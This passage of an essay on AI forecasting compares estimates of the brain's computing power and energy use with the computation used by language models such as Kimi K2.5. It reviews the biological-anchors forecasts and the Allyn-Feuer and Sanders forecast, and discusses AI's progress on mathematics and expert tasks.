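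This is a good reason not to build AI by copying natural history, but the figure depends heavily on the level of detail. If each individual instead needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 30 years, a million of them would use about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ joules at El Capitan's efficiency, which is as much energy as humanity used every 11 days in 2010. Counting every worm in Cotra's total raises the figure, since 10⁴¹ FLOP at the same efficiency would take about three billion years of human energy use.

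Engineers can select much more efficiently than nature did. Most of the animals in Cotra's total were tiny worms, whose survival seldom had anything to do with intelligence. An engineer can test for the wanted ability directly and stop a failing run early. Training a neural network is more efficient still. Natural selection provides information only about which animals left more offspring, while a training program calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the error. It does this for all parameters at once, using only about twice as much computation as running the network.

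Cotra's genome anchor allows for some of this efficiency, and its median is a hundred-millionth of the evolution anchor's. She gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight. On the blog Cold Takes, *"Biological Anchors" Is About Bounding, Not Pinpointing, AI Timelines* defends her method as a way to bound the date. The evolution anchor works better as an upper limit than as a best guess, but it is an unreliable upper limit if simulating the environment takes more computation than simulating the brains.

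### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argued that Carlsmith and Cotra had greatly underestimated the brain's computing power. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They estimated the probability of each of ten steps toward it, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

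| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not cause a long delay | 70% |
| AI itself does not prompt a delay | 90% |
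| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Simulation cost enters at the third step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, about 100,000 times the figures Cotra used. A factor of 1,000 comes from the complexity of neurons, for which they rely on the network that Beniaguev's team trained to imitate a single cell. The remaining factor of 100 comes from how often neurons compute. They argue that a neuron can fire about 100 times a second and that it performs computation at each of those opportunities, whether or not it fires.

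At $2.50 an hour for 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s on Nvidia's H100 chip, 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. The forecasters expected the price of computing to fall by less than a factor of 100, so most of the improvement would have to come from AI that needs much less computation than a brain. They allowed for this with an 80% chance that AGI would need between 1/10,000 and 10,000 times the brain's computation.

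The case for the higher brain figure has three weaknesses. The network that imitates a neuron gives only an upper bound on the computation required. Carlsmith's estimate already included the work of deciding whether to fire, at up to a million FLOP/s per neuron. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also describe his four methods as converging on 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, but the range he found plausible was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

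Their forecast doesn't depend mainly on simulation cost. Even if the third step were certain, the probabilities of the other nine steps would multiply to 2.5%. A reader who accepts Carlsmith's figure can therefore still agree with their conclusion, and to reject it would have to dispute their views on algorithms, robots, factories and politics.

### How the forecasts have held up

Cotra's forecast now looks too late, although her general approach has done well. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed the forecast in February 2026, using John Crox's 2025 assessment of Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Cotra was close on how fast spending would grow and how fast the price of computation would fall. Her largest error was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was around 200%.

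She had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She chose a slower rate because she thought progress on a simple test would be faster than progress towards transformative AI. The opposite happened, and she had said that she had researched this part of the model least.

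With better data, the yearly gain was a factor of 10.7 instead of the expected 3.6. At that rate, the 10¹² improvement in the simplified example takes 12 years instead of 22. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, the estimated date for AGI moved to 2030. The retrospective has tested the model's inputs, but not yet its forecast of when AGI will arrive.

These results also show that an error in the brain estimate would change the date little while progress is this fast, because each extra factor of ten in training computation adds about one year. If the brain performs 10²¹ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵, training might take 10⁶ to 10¹² times as much computation, since a larger model usually needs more data as well, and the date would be 6 to 12 years later. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an atom-by-atom simulation, because growth would have to continue until the computer used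 more power than the Sun produces.

Not everyone thinks the success of some inputs vindicates the method. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected new kinds of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. No such shift had occurred by early 2026, but he was right to expect AI sooner than the 2050s. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that the elaborate model depended on a few guesses, including one about algorithms.

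Nobody can score Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast until 2043, but some of their evidence is already out of date. In 2023 they pointed out that self-driving cars had made no difference to the work of taxi drivers after 16 years of investment. By the spring of 2025, Waymo was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week.

### The computing power of a language model

Forecasters in 2020 had to guess how much computing power a broadly capable AI would use. Language models with published designs now provide an example. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and let anyone download it. It has about a trillion parameters, but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Each of these active parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic is:

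2 × 32 billion parameters = 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token

6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP × 50 tokens per second = 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s

Fifty tokens per second is a typical speed for one conversation. The total computation is somewhat higher in long conversations because the model also compares each new token with earlier ones.

| System | FLOP/s | Compared with Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 at 50 tokens per second | 3 × 10¹² | 1 |
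| Bottom of Carlsmith's range | 10¹³ | 3 |
| Carlsmith's best guess | 10¹⁵ | 300 |
| Top of Carlsmith's range | 10¹⁷ | 30,000 |
| Roadmap's spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 300,000 |
| Roadmap's neurons with compartments | 10²² | 3 billion |
| Every atom in 86 billion neurons | 5 × 10⁴³ | 2 × 10³¹ |

The model can write programs, translate and solve hard mathematical problems with less computing power than the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range, so the tasks it does well don't require anything like a detailed brain simulation. This doesn't prove that 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s is enough for brain-equivalent AI, because the model can't do everything a person can.

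These rates are not a fair comparison of speed, because a token is not equivalent to a second of thought. Cotra tried to correct for this with the "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second. By that standard, Kimi K2.5 processes about ten subjective seconds of text every second, using only about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. But this comparison counts only reading, and a person who is reading also sees the room, keeps her balance and remembers what she has to do later. A model may also write thousands of tokens of reasoning to settle something a person notices at a glance.

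A better comparison is between the computation a person and a model use to finish the same task. By Carlsmith's best guess, a person's brain uses 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour of work, as much as Kimi K2.5 uses to generate 56 million tokens. If the model finishes an hour-long task in 100,000 tokens, it uses about 1/560 of the person's computation. If it fails after 100 million tokens, it has used more computation than the person without finishing the task.

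Training is a separate expense. It takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and Moonshot trained the model on roughly 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion parameters × 30 trillion tokens ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That training computation is six times what a brain performs in 30 years by Carlsmith's best guess, and far less than the 10²⁸ operations of Cotra's lifetime anchor. It excludes failed experiments and the later stages of training, in which the model practised on problems. One trained model can serve millions of users, whereas each person has to learn everything afresh. Once those users have generated about 90 trillion tokens, the original training, spread over those tokens, adds no more computation per token than generating each one takes.

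### Energy

The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued in 2015 that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts, about half of humanity's power use at the time, while the brain runs on some 10 watts. He expected the gap to take 120 years to close. Sandberg replied that any such figure depends on how many operations one assumes the brain performs. Ten terawatts would support 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second at the 25 nanojoules per operation that an average computer then used. The only comparable estimate he could find was Thagard's, which treats even single proteins as possible processors.

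An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak and draws 700 watts. By Carlsmith's best guess, the chip therefore needs 35 times as much power as the brain for the same computation, while Krauss put the gap at a factor of a trillion. Carlsmith's gap would be larger in practice because chips rarely run at their peak.

Data centres use so much power mainly because they do so much at once. A human brain uses 20 watts, whether or not the person is doing useful work. The 100,000 chips in the Colossus cluster draw 70 megawatts at full load, as much as 3.5 million brains, but a cluster that size can serve a huge number of conversations at the same time. If a chip running Kimi K2.5 reaches a tenth of its peak speed, each conversation uses about 22 watts, though the rest of the server and the cooling might double that.

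Even a very large energy penalty would not make a machine impractical. One that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 200 kilowatts, which would cost $20 an hour at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Many skilled workers earn more than that. The hardware would cost more than the electricity. About 286 H100s draw 200 kilowatts, and renting them at the price Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed would cost around $700 an hour. A millionfold penalty would raise the electricity bill to $2,000 an hour, which might be worth paying for a few important problems but not for ordinary work.

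The online essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain is already within a factor of about ten of the physical limits for a computer of its size. If so, ordinary chips may never do the same work on much less energy than the brain uses. The essay estimates that fetching the connection strengths of a brain-sized network from memory a hundred times a second would alone take 300 kilowatts. That electricity would cost $30 an hour, but a program can spread the cost over many conversations by using each value for all of them before fetching the next.

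The energy a brain uses for a task may also have little to do with how much the task requires. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. The person's brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour. A 100-watt computer that took 100 microseconds would use a hundredth of a joule.

In other cases the machine uses more energy than the person. Winfield estimated that AlphaGo used 50,000 times as much energy as Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016. That implies about 5 megawatts, which is probably much too high, since DeepMind later reported that this version ran on 48 of Google's AI chips. A year later, its successor AlphaGo Zero beat it by 100 games to none using four chips. Both versions played the same game, so the energy used by the first machine to win is a poor guide to how much energy Go requires.

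### Expert work without a simulated brain

Mathematics provides some of the clearest evidence about what AI can do without copying a brain. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had been an open research problem, so the system could not have learned the answer from its training data. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

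AI can also do many software tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten, the evaluation group METR found in early 2026 that AI could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, and was close to managing tasks that take a day. Learned models also predict protein shapes and forecast the weather at least as well as specialists' earlier methods. None of these systems calculates what a neuron's membrane or ion channels would do, so premise 3 is false for these tasks.

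People still learn many things, including language, from far fewer examples. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote a radiology company's founder as saying that a radiologist needs to see a rare condition only once to recognise it again.

The gap looks different if sight, sound and touch count as data. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders roughly estimate that the senses send the brain 5 × 10¹⁶ bits in 30 years, about a hundred times as much as Kimi K2.5's training text at 16 bits per token. But people who are blind from birth receive much less and reason just as well, so the amount of sensory data can't be the whole explanation.

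Machines also use more energy to learn than brains do. Training Kimi K2.5 on H100s at 40% of their peak speed would use about 2.8 gigawatt-hours, about 500 times the 5.3 megawatt-hours a brain uses in 30 years.

Physical skill is the other large gap. No robot can yet walk into an unfamiliar house and cook, clean and mend things as well as an ordinary adult. Text doesn't record how hard to grip a wet glass, and a robot practising in the real world can't repeat an action millions of times a day, as a program can in a game of Go. Practice in simulation helps only as far as the simulation is accurate. Winfield, who has long built robots this way, reports that designs that work perfectly in simulation often fail in the real world.

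Sceptics can also reply that the machines' computing needs are low partly because language models learn from text written by people, who had already done much of the work of discovering arithmetic, grammar and law. Creating such a model from nothing would indeed be harder. But this doesn't increase the computation needed to run the finished model, and people also learn from earlier generations. AlphaGo Zero, moreover, reached superhuman strength without any record of human games.

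Another reply is that test scores overstate how well AI can do a job. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five to ten years. Seven years later there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists, partly because the job includes talking to doctors, noticing that something looks wrong and dealing with cases unlike any in the data. Forecasters should therefore be more cautious about using test scores to predict when AI will replace workers. But none of the obstacles in radiology came from lacking the computing power to simulate a radiologist's brain.

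Chirimuuta could call these systems an alien kind of intelligence, but they could still be brain-equivalent. Van Rooij and colleagues' prediction that human-like AI will turn out to be a decoy may prove true of conversation or care work, but it is hard to apply to mathematical proofs, because a proof that survives careful checking is a real proof.

The sceptics' best remaining argument is that the abilities machines still lack depend on the brain's detailed physics, but the lack of a physical skill is poor evidence that the skill needs enormous computing power. Winfield gives the example of toddlers, who learn that they can stack wooden blocks, bang them together to make a noise or stand on them to reach a shelf. No machine yet has that general ability to learn from play. Engineers also can't yet build a robot that flies as well as a fruit fly, which can take off, dodge a hand and land upside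 down on a ceiling. But the fly does this with about 140,000 neurons, and one graphics processor can run a model of that many neurons in real time.
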